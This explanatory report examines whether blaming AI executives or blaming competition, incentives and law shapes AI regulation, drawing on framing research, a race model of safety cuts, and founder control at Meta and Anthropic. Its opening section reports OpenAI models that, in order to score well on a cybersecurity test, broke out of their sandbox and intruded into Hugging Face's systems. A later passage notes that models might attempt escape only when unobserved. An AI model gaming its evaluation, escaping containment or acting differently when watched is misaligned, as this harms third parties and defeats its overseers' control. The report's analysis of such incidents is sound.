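# Personalized and structural framings of AI risk and their effects on regulation

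## What does it mean to frame AI risk around people or around structures?

People explain the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some point to the individuals in charge, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Others point to the conditions they work under, such as competition between companies and countries, the money at stake, and gaps in the law. Both explanations can be true of the same event, since usually someone made a decision that the conditions made likely. Scholars of political communication call the choice between such explanations a choice of frame, and since the 1980s they have studied how much these choices affect public opinion. For AI, the practical question is whether the choice affects which rules people support, which rules legislators propose, and which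 become law and last.

### One breach, two accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on hard cybersecurity problems. According to *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), the models concluded that they would score best by stealing the answers. They broke out of the sandbox, the sealed test environment, and got into the databases of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took thousands of actions over several days. On July 16 Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it suspected was the work of an autonomous AI agent, and on July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*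 (Fatimah, 2026).

Told through an executive's choices, the story runs roughly as follows. Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, gave powerful models a hacking test in a sandbox that failed to contain them. Its researchers learned that the agents had gone rogue, but the company failed to take more drastic action. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called this "reckless" in a letter to Altman. OpenAI then published a report with many important details redacted. In October, Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them, as Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. The natural remedy under this framing is to hold Altman accountable. Hawley gave him 16 questions and a deadline of October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Casar and 18 other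 House Democrats asked for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, and that Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that three of those executives pause development.

The same breach can be explained through competition and law with little mention of individuals. Toner once sat on OpenAI's board, yet her article names no AI executive. She writes that developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one. The US government had begun to require tests before a company releases a model, but both models were in use inside OpenAI and one was unreleased. No existing policy for frontier models (the most advanced ones) would have required anyone to tell the public or even a government agency. A year earlier, Toner had said that AI teams had several times cut corners to launch before a rival, a remark quoted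 in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025). She was speaking of product launches in general, so it is an inference that competition contributed to this escape. Her remedies, which do not depend on who runs OpenAI, are regular tests of the best models in internal use, perhaps every quarter, and in the longer run incident-reporting rules and resident examiners like those in large banks.

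### The terms

A frame is the choice of what a story stresses, which suggests what the problem is and who should fix it. *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001) uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition: to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". Entman added that the selection promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a treatment. Hawley's letter has all four. The problem is a company that lost control, the cause is staff who knew and did too little, the moral judgement is the word "reckless", and the treatment is compulsory answers. Toner's article has a definition, a cause and a treatment, but much less moral judgement. Both can be accurate, because framing works by emphasis and doesn't require false statements.

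Personalized framing explains a risk or harm by the character, motives or decisions of named people. Structural framing explains it by incentives, competition, law or institutions. Few accounts use only one of these framings. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, used it to remove the clothes from photographs of women without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* traced the images to specific design decisions by executives and engineers at a company that reports to Musk. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) used the scandal to argue for international regulation of AI, but it too opens with Musk, who had dismissed the attempt to stop such images as an "excuse for censorship".

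The two framings often differ on how free an executive is to act. When Altman said at the end of November 2026 that superintelligence needed limits, Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something ..." The joke works only if Altman could slow down by himself. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei had meanwhile asked for a waiver of US antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown, which makes sense only if a company can do little alone.

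The political scientist Shanto Iyengar's older terms for this distinction are episodic framing, which presents an issue through a particular case, and thematic framing, which presents it through general conditions. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto lens and a wide-angle lens. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) framed the story episodically, focusing on the three people, their dismissal and the dispute over whether the company had put its interests before safety. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, used the same firings to make the thematic point that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

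Episodic and personalized framing are different, though some research nearly equates them. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (2022), a study of news about the economic crisis, pairs personalized news with the episodic frame and contextualized news with the thematic one. But a report on the Hugging Face breach that mentions only the models is episodic and has no named culprit, while a survey of ten years of Altman's decisions is personalized and covers far more than one episode. *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (Iyengar, 1996) summarises Iyengar's experiments on television news, in which episodic coverage of problems such as poverty led viewers to blame individuals. These results are difficult to apply to AI because the individual in a story about poverty is usually poor, whereas the individual in a story about AI is usually very powerful,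 and blaming a powerful person may have quite different political consequences.

Attribution of responsibility is a person's judgment about who caused a problem and who should solve or relieve it. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an earlier article by Iyengar, calls the first causal responsibility and the second responsibility for treatment. Someone can hold OpenAI responsible for the breach and Congress responsible for preventing the next one. A survey that asks only who is to blame will miss people's views on responsibility for treatment.

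Issue salience is how important an issue is to someone, regardless of which side they take. If a voter has always favoured safety tests for AI but starts choosing candidates on that basis after a breach, the issue has become more salient to them while their opinion has stayed the same.

A hard issue is a technical one on which most people have no settled gut reaction or party line, such as how often a company should test a model that only its own staff use. One sign that party lines have not yet formed among legislators is a bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Two senators are weak evidence about the public, however, and AI may not stay a hard issue for long.

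A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event, such as a scandal, that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. The breach was an obvious candidate, and within a day Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether it would finally lead to AI safety regulation. A bipartisan House bill for an AI "kill switch" followed. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, its supporters presented it as a basic safety mechanism for AI that can act independently.

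### Person, company, system

People can blame an AI harm on a person, a company, or the industry and the rules that govern it. Politicians often mix the three. Casar's office addressed its letter on the breach to Altman, asked about possible negligence by OpenAI, and called for federal guardrails that would apply to everyone. Hawley also wrote to Altman, though the conduct he called reckless was the company's.

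In *Weathering the billionaire backlash*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2026) writes that most people do not analyse the world structurally and that their interest "alights on people with faces". He thinks voters move between these targets because a corporate scandal convinces them that the whole system is rotten, but they find it hard to be angry at a system, so they turn on the people or organisations that represent it. If he is right, anger at Altman may already include anger at the industry, and people who name him in a survey may not think he is the whole problem.

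A rough way to tell whether a harm comes mainly from a person, a company or the system is to imagine a different person or company in the same position. If a different chief executive at the same company would probably have avoided the harm, the person matters most. If any chief executive there would have had the same problem but a rival company would not, the cause is the company, perhaps its culture or its security. If every company in the same position would have had the problem, the cause is the system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had hacked into other organisations' networks. This weakens an explanation that blames only Altman, though two companies can make similar mistakes for separate reasons.

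Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety promise shows how all three targets can apply to a single act. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version released on February 24 removed that promise, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi treated the change as a matter of trust. He asked how far the company had broken its promises, and he named Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change and had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The company instead cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic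 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is an appeal to race dynamics, in which each developer cuts back on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. The argument may well be correct, but it came from the company whose conduct was in question, and there is some evidence about how much competition limits what a company can do. Landymore reported that on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. So a leading company can slow down by some weeks without a law or an agreement, though this doesn't show whether it could do so for a year.

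### Two kinds of rule

Some rules are person-directed, meaning they bind or punish individuals. One example is executive certification, which requires a chief executive to personally sign for the accuracy of a company's accounts and penalizes false signatures. Another is the prison term of up to 20 years in Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act for people who try to get around the bill's pauses and prohibitions.

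A structure-directed rule changes the conditions that all firms face. Examples include California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which centre on safety frameworks that developers of frontier models must write and publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds this approach spreading to other states and to proposals for a federal bill. Another example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would add mandatory incident reports and outside auditors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong. The commentary cautions that fewer reports of escapes could mean either that models have stopped trying to escape or that they try only when nobody is watching.

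Measures aimed at companies are harder to classify. The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. The institute openly distrusts the most powerful AI companies, saying they cannot be relied on to take reasonable care. Yet the rule is structure-directed, because it would apply to every frontier developer and change what each one pays for taking risks. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were debating a duty for AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. That duty would also be structure-directed.

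The way a story frames AI risk therefore does not determine the kind of rule that follows. Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way "to stop AI oligarchs", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but most of its contents are structural. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a new federal department. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms for persons and a "corporate death penalty" for entities, so the bill reaches all three targets of blame. Conversely, someone who thinks competition pushes every company to skip tests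 might still want each chief executive to sign for the tests, because a personal signature makes skipping them riskier for the executive.

### From story to law

If the framing of AI risk affects regulation, it does so through a series of steps, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Link | What would have to change | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Whether coverage and speeches stress people or conditions | Counts of news stories, speeches, letters |
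| Blame | Whom people hold responsible for the cause and for the cure | Survey experiments |
| Support for rules | Which measures people favour | Survey experiments, polls |
| Salience | How much people care, and whether they act or vote on it | Polls on priorities, news attention |
| Bills | What legislators propose | Bill texts and their dates |
| Enacted law | What passes, and in what form | Statute books, legislative histories |
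| Durability | Whether the law survives repeal, lawsuits and weak enforcement | The record over later years |

Brutger and Guisinger (2021), in *Framing Layoffs*, argue for the early links between framing and regulation in a field other than AI. In their account, the reasons news reports give for factory closures and mass layoffs change whom the public holds responsible, which in turn shapes politicians' incentives. These frames also affect which policies people prefer. News framing may therefore influence laws both through what the public wants and through what politicians fear the public will punish.

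A story can have a large effect on whom people blame and still have little effect on their support for regulation, partly because the effect shrinks from one step to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story raises the share of people who blame a chief executive by 10 percentage points, and that blaming him makes a person 20 points likelier to back a licensing law. Through blame, the story then raises support for the law by two points (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02), which would be hard to detect in a poll of a thousand people. The story may also raise or lower support in other ways. A frightening story might raise support for rules without changing blame, and a story about one bad executive might lead people to think that dismissing him is enough.

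Public support for a rule may not produce a law. Many people may favour the rule and never think about it again, in which case a legislator gains little by pushing it. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills in the US Congress die. Legislation can also begin before the public reacts to an incident. The final text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Its drafters had almost certainly begun work before the public knew whose models had broken into Hugging Face, so the breach may have drawn attention to the bill but is very unlikely to have inspired it.

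An existing law does not necessarily cover the event that people have in mind when they ask for one. Several states already had AI incident-reporting laws when the breach happened. According to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, these laws arguably did not apply to it, and any report they did require would have contained very little information.

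## What are the arguments for naming people and for naming structures?

The structural case rests largely on race dynamics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of these dynamics two years before OpenAI was founded. The model includes teams but no individual executives.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 a team values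 a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 are racing, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then reduces its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. Each extra win is worth 1 to it, so this adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The reduction also creates a one-point risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which subtracts about 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

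Each team stops cutting safety when a further cut would no longer benefit it. The gain from a small cut is proportional to s·e/µ and the loss to 1/n, and the two balance at s = µ/(e·n), which here is 0.5. The winning AI then causes a disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Both teams would be better off if neither had cut safety, but neither would gain by reversing its cuts alone.

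If enmity is only 0.5, the first one-point cut brings a gain of half a point, which just equals its cost. No team has a reason to start, and the risk is zero. The results also depend on what the teams know. For two teams and µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
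| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. This complicates the case for requiring companies to publish what their models can do, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. More competitors usually increase the risk. With enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, it rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

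The remedies that follow are mostly structural: mergers, joint projects, and agreements that let teams move away from the bad outcome together. But enmity is an attitude that people hold, so the model can also account for two chief executives who loathe each other.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that skimping on safety speeds a team up, and the structural argument holds only if this is true of real companies. A developer whose unsafe models drive customers away would have less reason to skimp. The model also leaves out governments, and it covers only a single race, so no team can punish another for skimping.

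### Would a new chief executive change anything?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave a broader version of the argument. At the time, analysts commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change what people do with AI. To distinguish structural risks, they asked whether better behaviour by one person could greatly reduce the chance of harm. With misuse or an accident it could, but in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep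 than what set the snow off.

By the same argument, replacing an AI company's chief executive would not reduce the danger. If public anger led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, his successor would have the same rivals, the same investors and the same reasons to launch first.

The race model supports this argument only in part. The paper does not cover the case where one of two teams has a leader who refuses to cut safety at all, whatever the rival does, but its assumptions are enough to work it out. With µ = 1, enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the rival's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, because it no longer has to keep pace with an opponent that is also cutting safety. The rival wins two races in three, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. Among five teams, one such refusal lowers the risk only from 80% to about 75%, because the other four keep racing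 each other. So the argument gets stronger as the number of serious competitors grows.

In the two-team case, the scrupulous team does better than it would in the race, with an expected payoff of 0.33 against 0.25. But it would do better still by secretly cutting corners once the rival had relaxed, so its promise not to helps only if the rival believes it. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 is a reason for rivals to doubt such promises and to want a law that makes them binding.

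Anthropic's statements to investors fit the structural case fairly well. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as Zvi, reviews the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. On his reading, Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did, and it expected to lose to its rivals unless its AI learned to improve itself. The training delay that Amodei announced five weeks later suggests the company had slightly more freedom than that.

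An individual also plays a part in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The crash does show the power of incentives, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue, but a chief executive who had asked first about safety might have changed those incentives within a week.

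Some people dislike the structural framing because it seems to excuse everyone. In a LessWrong discussion, *why i hate the accident vs misuse ai x risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that "structural" suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He contrasted it with "accident", a word that did not stop people from blaming Boeing for the 737 MAX. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not say that nobody is to blame, but readers could easily infer it. They also admit that structural remedies are hard, because domestic regulators often lack money and competence and no international authority can impose a rule on every country.

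### Founder control at Anthropic and Meta

One argument for naming people is that few of them hold power. According to TechTarget, an MIT-led survey asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 categories of AI risk. Their main concerns included unsafe deployment under competitive pressure, a structural risk, and the concentration of power in a few organisations or governments. Even assuming better safeguards, the experts gave five categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, including the concentration of power but not competitive pressure. They may think that good rules can control competitive pressure more easily than they can spread out power.

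Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26, describes two special shares that carry no right to profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters even if they all vote together.

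Some of the terms limit the founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among the public shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and one of the five seats is empty. The financial terms hardly constrain the founders, since each could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

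The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said the extra votes would help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even so, a story in which Dario Amodei alone decides what Anthropic does would contradict the filing, because he is one of seven founders and the trust picks most of the board.

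Meta is much closer to one-man control. Gioino (2026) reports the figures in the title of *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, gives a lower figure of about 56.1%, but it counts only the seven holding entities that signed a written consent on October 20. Those entities approved a new class of non-voting stock without needing any other shareholder's agreement. A special committee of independent directors had recommended the change.

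Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, points out that Zuckerberg can now issue nonvoting shares to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without weakening his control. Normally a founder has to give up some votes to raise that much money. Union pension funds and other shareholders have asked a Delaware court to stop the plan, arguing that it would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares while cementing his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

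### The failed removal of Altman

At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman's power did not come from votes. In November 2023 a non-profit's board controlled the company, and Altman held no direct stake in it. On November 17 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, who later wrote about the Hugging Face breach, was one of the four directors behind the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of those four directors, including Toner, had lost their seats.

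Supporters of a personalized framing can point out that OpenAI's board had full legal authority and still lost to one man, Sam Altman. Supporters of a structural framing can answer that the dismissal put at risk a deal in which staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and that the company depended on Microsoft for computing power. Both seem to be right. A chief executive whom the staff liked less would probably have stayed dismissed, and Altman might have too if Microsoft had not been ready to hire everyone.

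The episode suggests that removing the leader of an AI company, the most obvious remedy for someone who blames the leader, can be harder than it looks. It can't show whether a replacement would behave differently, because OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in those five days and neither had time to change anything.

### Why campaigners want a face

The American community organiser Saul Alinsky made the best-known tactical argument for naming people in his 1971 handbook *Rules for Radicals*. He told campaigners to pick a target, freeze it, personalize it and polarize it. Freezing a target meant stopping it from passing responsibility to someone else. He thought a particular person inside a corporation or city hall made a better target than the institution itself, because in a complicated society almost everyone can say that the real decision lies elsewhere.

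Race dynamics make it easy for executives to pass responsibility along, because they can always say that a rival would have done the same thing. Anthropic made this kind of move, which Alinsky wanted to block, when it cited competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. The explanation may still be true, so a campaigner who freezes Amodei as the target gives up some accuracy to gain pressure.

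Alinsky had in mind demands that the target could grant. Zuckerberg could stop Meta from training a particular model, but no chief executive can pass a licensing law. Legislators can, so a campaign that followed his rule closely might do better to name the committee chair who is holding up the bill. Naming an AI executive would then serve to get the public interested instead.

Culpepper has remarked that "it's hard to focus anger on the system." In *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, a podcast interview by Kempf (2026), he said he thinks most people already hold the views that a scandal brings out, for instance that governments seem unable to write the rules for large companies, but issues such as immigration and taxes crowd them out. In his account, a scandal concentrates attention on those views and helps people connect them. If he is right, a personalized story mainly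 makes an issue more salient, and an experiment that measures only whether people change their minds could miss most of its effect.

Culpepper's account allows the face of a scandal to be an organisation, and the scandals he studies are mostly corporate, so his evidence does not show that the face must be a person's. "OpenAI lost control of its models" might arouse as much anger as "Sam Altman lost control of his models". Anyone who argues for naming executives needs evidence that doing so adds something beyond naming the company.

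### Is founder control a person or a structure?

Zuckerberg's power over Meta depends on Meta's charter and on company law that permits such charters. Founders of other companies have similar arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Founder control may help companies, or it may be that only founders with very promising companies can demand it, but in either case investors have had little reason to refuse.

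"Zuckerberg has too much power" and "the law lets founders keep too much power" describe the same fact. Another founder with the same shares would have the same control but might use it differently. The structure determines how much one person's character matters, and at Meta it matters a great deal.

The argument that a chief executive who slows down would be replaced is weaker at the companies with the most powerful founders. At an ordinary company, shareholders can dismiss an executive who gives up market share for safety, so the job goes to people who are willing to race. Meta's shareholders cannot dismiss Zuckerberg, so he could slow down and keep his position, or press on when his investors want caution. He would still face competition if he slowed down, but he cannot blame his shareholders for a decision to race.

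The overlap extends to remedies. The pension funds that sued over Meta's new stock named Zuckerberg and the directors personally, but they want to stop a change in the share structure. A stock exchange could limit personal power through a structural rule that makes all founders' extra votes expire after some years. A rule directed at a person, such as making a chief executive liable for skipped safety tests, is fairer and probably more effective where one person actually makes the decision.

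The two framings still lead people to ask for different things. A story about Zuckerberg's character leads them to ask who should run Meta, while a story about share classes leads them to ask what the law should allow. This makes the framings' effects hard to compare in experiments. An experiment that compares a story about Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes with one about competition between companies changes the facts along with the frame, so either could explain a difference in the results. A cleaner design would give both groups the same facts and change only who or what the story emphasizes.

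### Four rival predictions

One prediction is that naming people draws attention that helps regulation. Anger at Altman or Musk would make AI more prominent in public debate, and legislators would respond with rules for the whole industry, because those are the kind of rules they can make. If this is right, personalized stories should raise interest in AI more than structural ones do, and raise support for measures such as licensing and audits at least as much. In past reforms, broad laws should also have followed bursts of coverage about individuals. The prediction would fail if the attention faded before legislators voted on a bill.

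A less hopeful view is that naming people diverts demand towards punishment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that attention to the last step before a harm puts the "policy spotlight" on measures such as ethical guidelines and punishing guilty individuals. People who blame Altman would then want him fined, fired or jailed, and would consider the matter closed once that happened. Support for rules aimed at individuals should rise while support for rules aimed at structures stays flat or falls. People can want both, so diversion occurs only if support for structural rules falls, or at least rises less than it does after a structural story. Researchers who make respondents choose one remedy from a list will find diversion whether or not it exists, so they need to ask about each remedy separately.

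Naming people might also polarize opinion along party lines. Safety testing is a hard issue, but many people already have an opinion of Elon Musk and could base their view of a testing rule on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks on Musk raise support for an AI law by ten points among Democrats and lower it by ten points among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, average support would not change, and a study that reported only the average would miss the effect. The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, provides some evidence on whether this happens. Culpepper gave Kempf a reason to doubt that it does, which is that corporate scandals are among the few events that left-wing and right-wing media cover in a similar way. Party loyalties to executives are also unstable, as the falling-out between Musk and Donald Trump showed.

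Finally, the two framings may work together, with a named person getting the public's attention and a structural account guiding legislators' response. Culpepper told Kempf that in almost every reform he had studied, public outrage created an opportunity and someone who had been promoting a solution for years got it adopted. He does not think the outrage supplies the policy details, and he expects laws made this way to over-regulate at first. If the framings do work together, stories with both a culprit and a systemic cause should do better than stories with only one, and past scandals should have produced lasting rules mainly where someone had a proposal ready.

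Successful reforms usually had both a famous culprit and a proposal ready, so studying them alone can't distinguish this last prediction from the idea that attention is enough. Telling the two apart requires looking at scandals that had a famous culprit but no proposal ready, and at proposals that became law without a culprit. AI may already have some examples of the second kind, since California passed S.B. 53 well before the Hugging Face breach.

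## Does the way a story is told change whom people blame?

The prediction that personalized stories divert the public towards punishment depends on the assumption that such stories change whom people blame. Shanto Iyengar tested a form of that assumption on television viewers in the 1980s, and later researchers have disagreed about how well his results hold up.

### Iyengar's television experiments

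For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Iyengar had residents of Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotaped news. According to *Iyengar (1987) “Television News and Citizens’ Explanations of National Affairs”* (2008), a set of course notes on an earlier article, each viewer saw seven stories, of which Iyengar varied only one, so the purpose was hard to guess. For unemployment, one version described high joblessness in general and the other followed one unemployed person. Viewers then explained the problem in their own words. Iyengar's book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) covers crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret sale of arms to Iran.

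Episodic stories led viewers to blame individuals, while stories that treated a problem in general terms led them to blame society, for instance failed government programmes or the economy. Viewers who watched the story about one unemployed person were more supportive of President Reagan, apparently because they saw joblessness as that person's problem and not the government's. Prinz noted in a 1992 review, also titled *Is Anyone Responsible?*, that episodic coverage of crime and terrorism raised support for the death penalty and for military intervention.

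These results suggest that a story about Sam Altman might shield from blame the legislators who have yet to write rules for his company, as a story about one jobless man shielded Reagan, though Altman is far more powerful than a jobless man. Iyengar also found that viewers thought badly of people they held responsible for causing a problem and well of people they held responsible for treating it, regardless of the viewers' party or income. AI executives are blamed for causing AI's risks but often claim to be treating them too, so a story about their warnings could improve their standing.

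Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, argued that Iyengar's evidence was weaker than its reputation because his findings on crime, poverty and unemployment pointed in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them. The abstract of Iyengar's 1987 article, *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, does report a significant influence on viewers' explanations, so the criticism probably fits some of his comparisons better than others. Springer and Harwood also cited an objection from Dhavan Shah and colleagues that Iyengar had mixed episodic with personalized framing, so either could have influenced viewers.

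Springer and Harwood then ran their own experiment on 197 students, using articles that called for the abolition of Social Security, the US public pension. One version used statistics. The other two each told the story of a retiree who wanted the programme abolished. One retiree was a 73-year-old chief executive who retired by choice, and the other was a 65-year-old forced out of work by memory problems. All three versions gave the same background and the same number of arguments, which makes this a cleaner test than most. The retirees' stories moved students further towards abolition than the statistics did. Only the chief executive's story worked by strengthening the belief that individuals are responsible for their own retirement. The reason is unclear, because the students rated the two men as equally typical of older people.

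In another experiment, Matthes did find that the frame significantly affected whom people held responsible. He also measured whether each participant habitually explains behaviour by character. This habit influenced answers only among people who were given the thematic story. Perhaps a vivid case pushes nearly everyone towards the same answer, while an account of general conditions leaves more room for people's habits to shape their answers.

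One study outside the laboratory found the opposite effect on blame of individuals. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* links an analysis of Dutch news about the 2009–2015 economic crisis to a panel survey of 3,270 people. Exposure to episodic news made people blame individual citizens less, and thematic news made no difference. A plausible reason is that the citizens in these stories were often victims of the crisis. Episodic news reduced blame of politicians and thematic news increased it, as Iyengar would have expected, but mainly among people with right-wing views on the economy. The study has the advantage of real news and real audiences, but it is weaker than an experiment because people chose what they watched and read.

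So a story about a person doesn't reliably lead people to blame that person. Blame seems to depend largely on how sympathetic the person is, and readers may sympathize less with an AI executive than with a Dutch worker in a recession.

### Complicated companies attract less blame

Knight and Goldstein (2026), in *Ambiguous Actorhood*, left individuals out of the story and varied the company's role in the offence. In March 2025 they showed 802 American adults a short invented news article about Fincorp, a financial firm caught evading tax through overseas havens. The offence was always the same, but in one version Fincorp acted alone, in another the culprit was one of its subsidiaries, and in the most complicated version it was a joint venture with a tangled structure, in which Fincorp took part. Three questions measured how far people blamed Fincorp, held it responsible and thought the evasion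 was its fault.

| Average answer | Fincorp alone | Subsidiary | Joint venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame of Fincorp (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Fincorp controlled and planned the act (1–7) | 6.48 | 5.82 | 5.53 |
| Hard to tell who was responsible (1–7) | 2.18 | 3.04 | 3.59 |
| Severity of the offence (1–5) | 4.11 | 4.16 | 3.85 |

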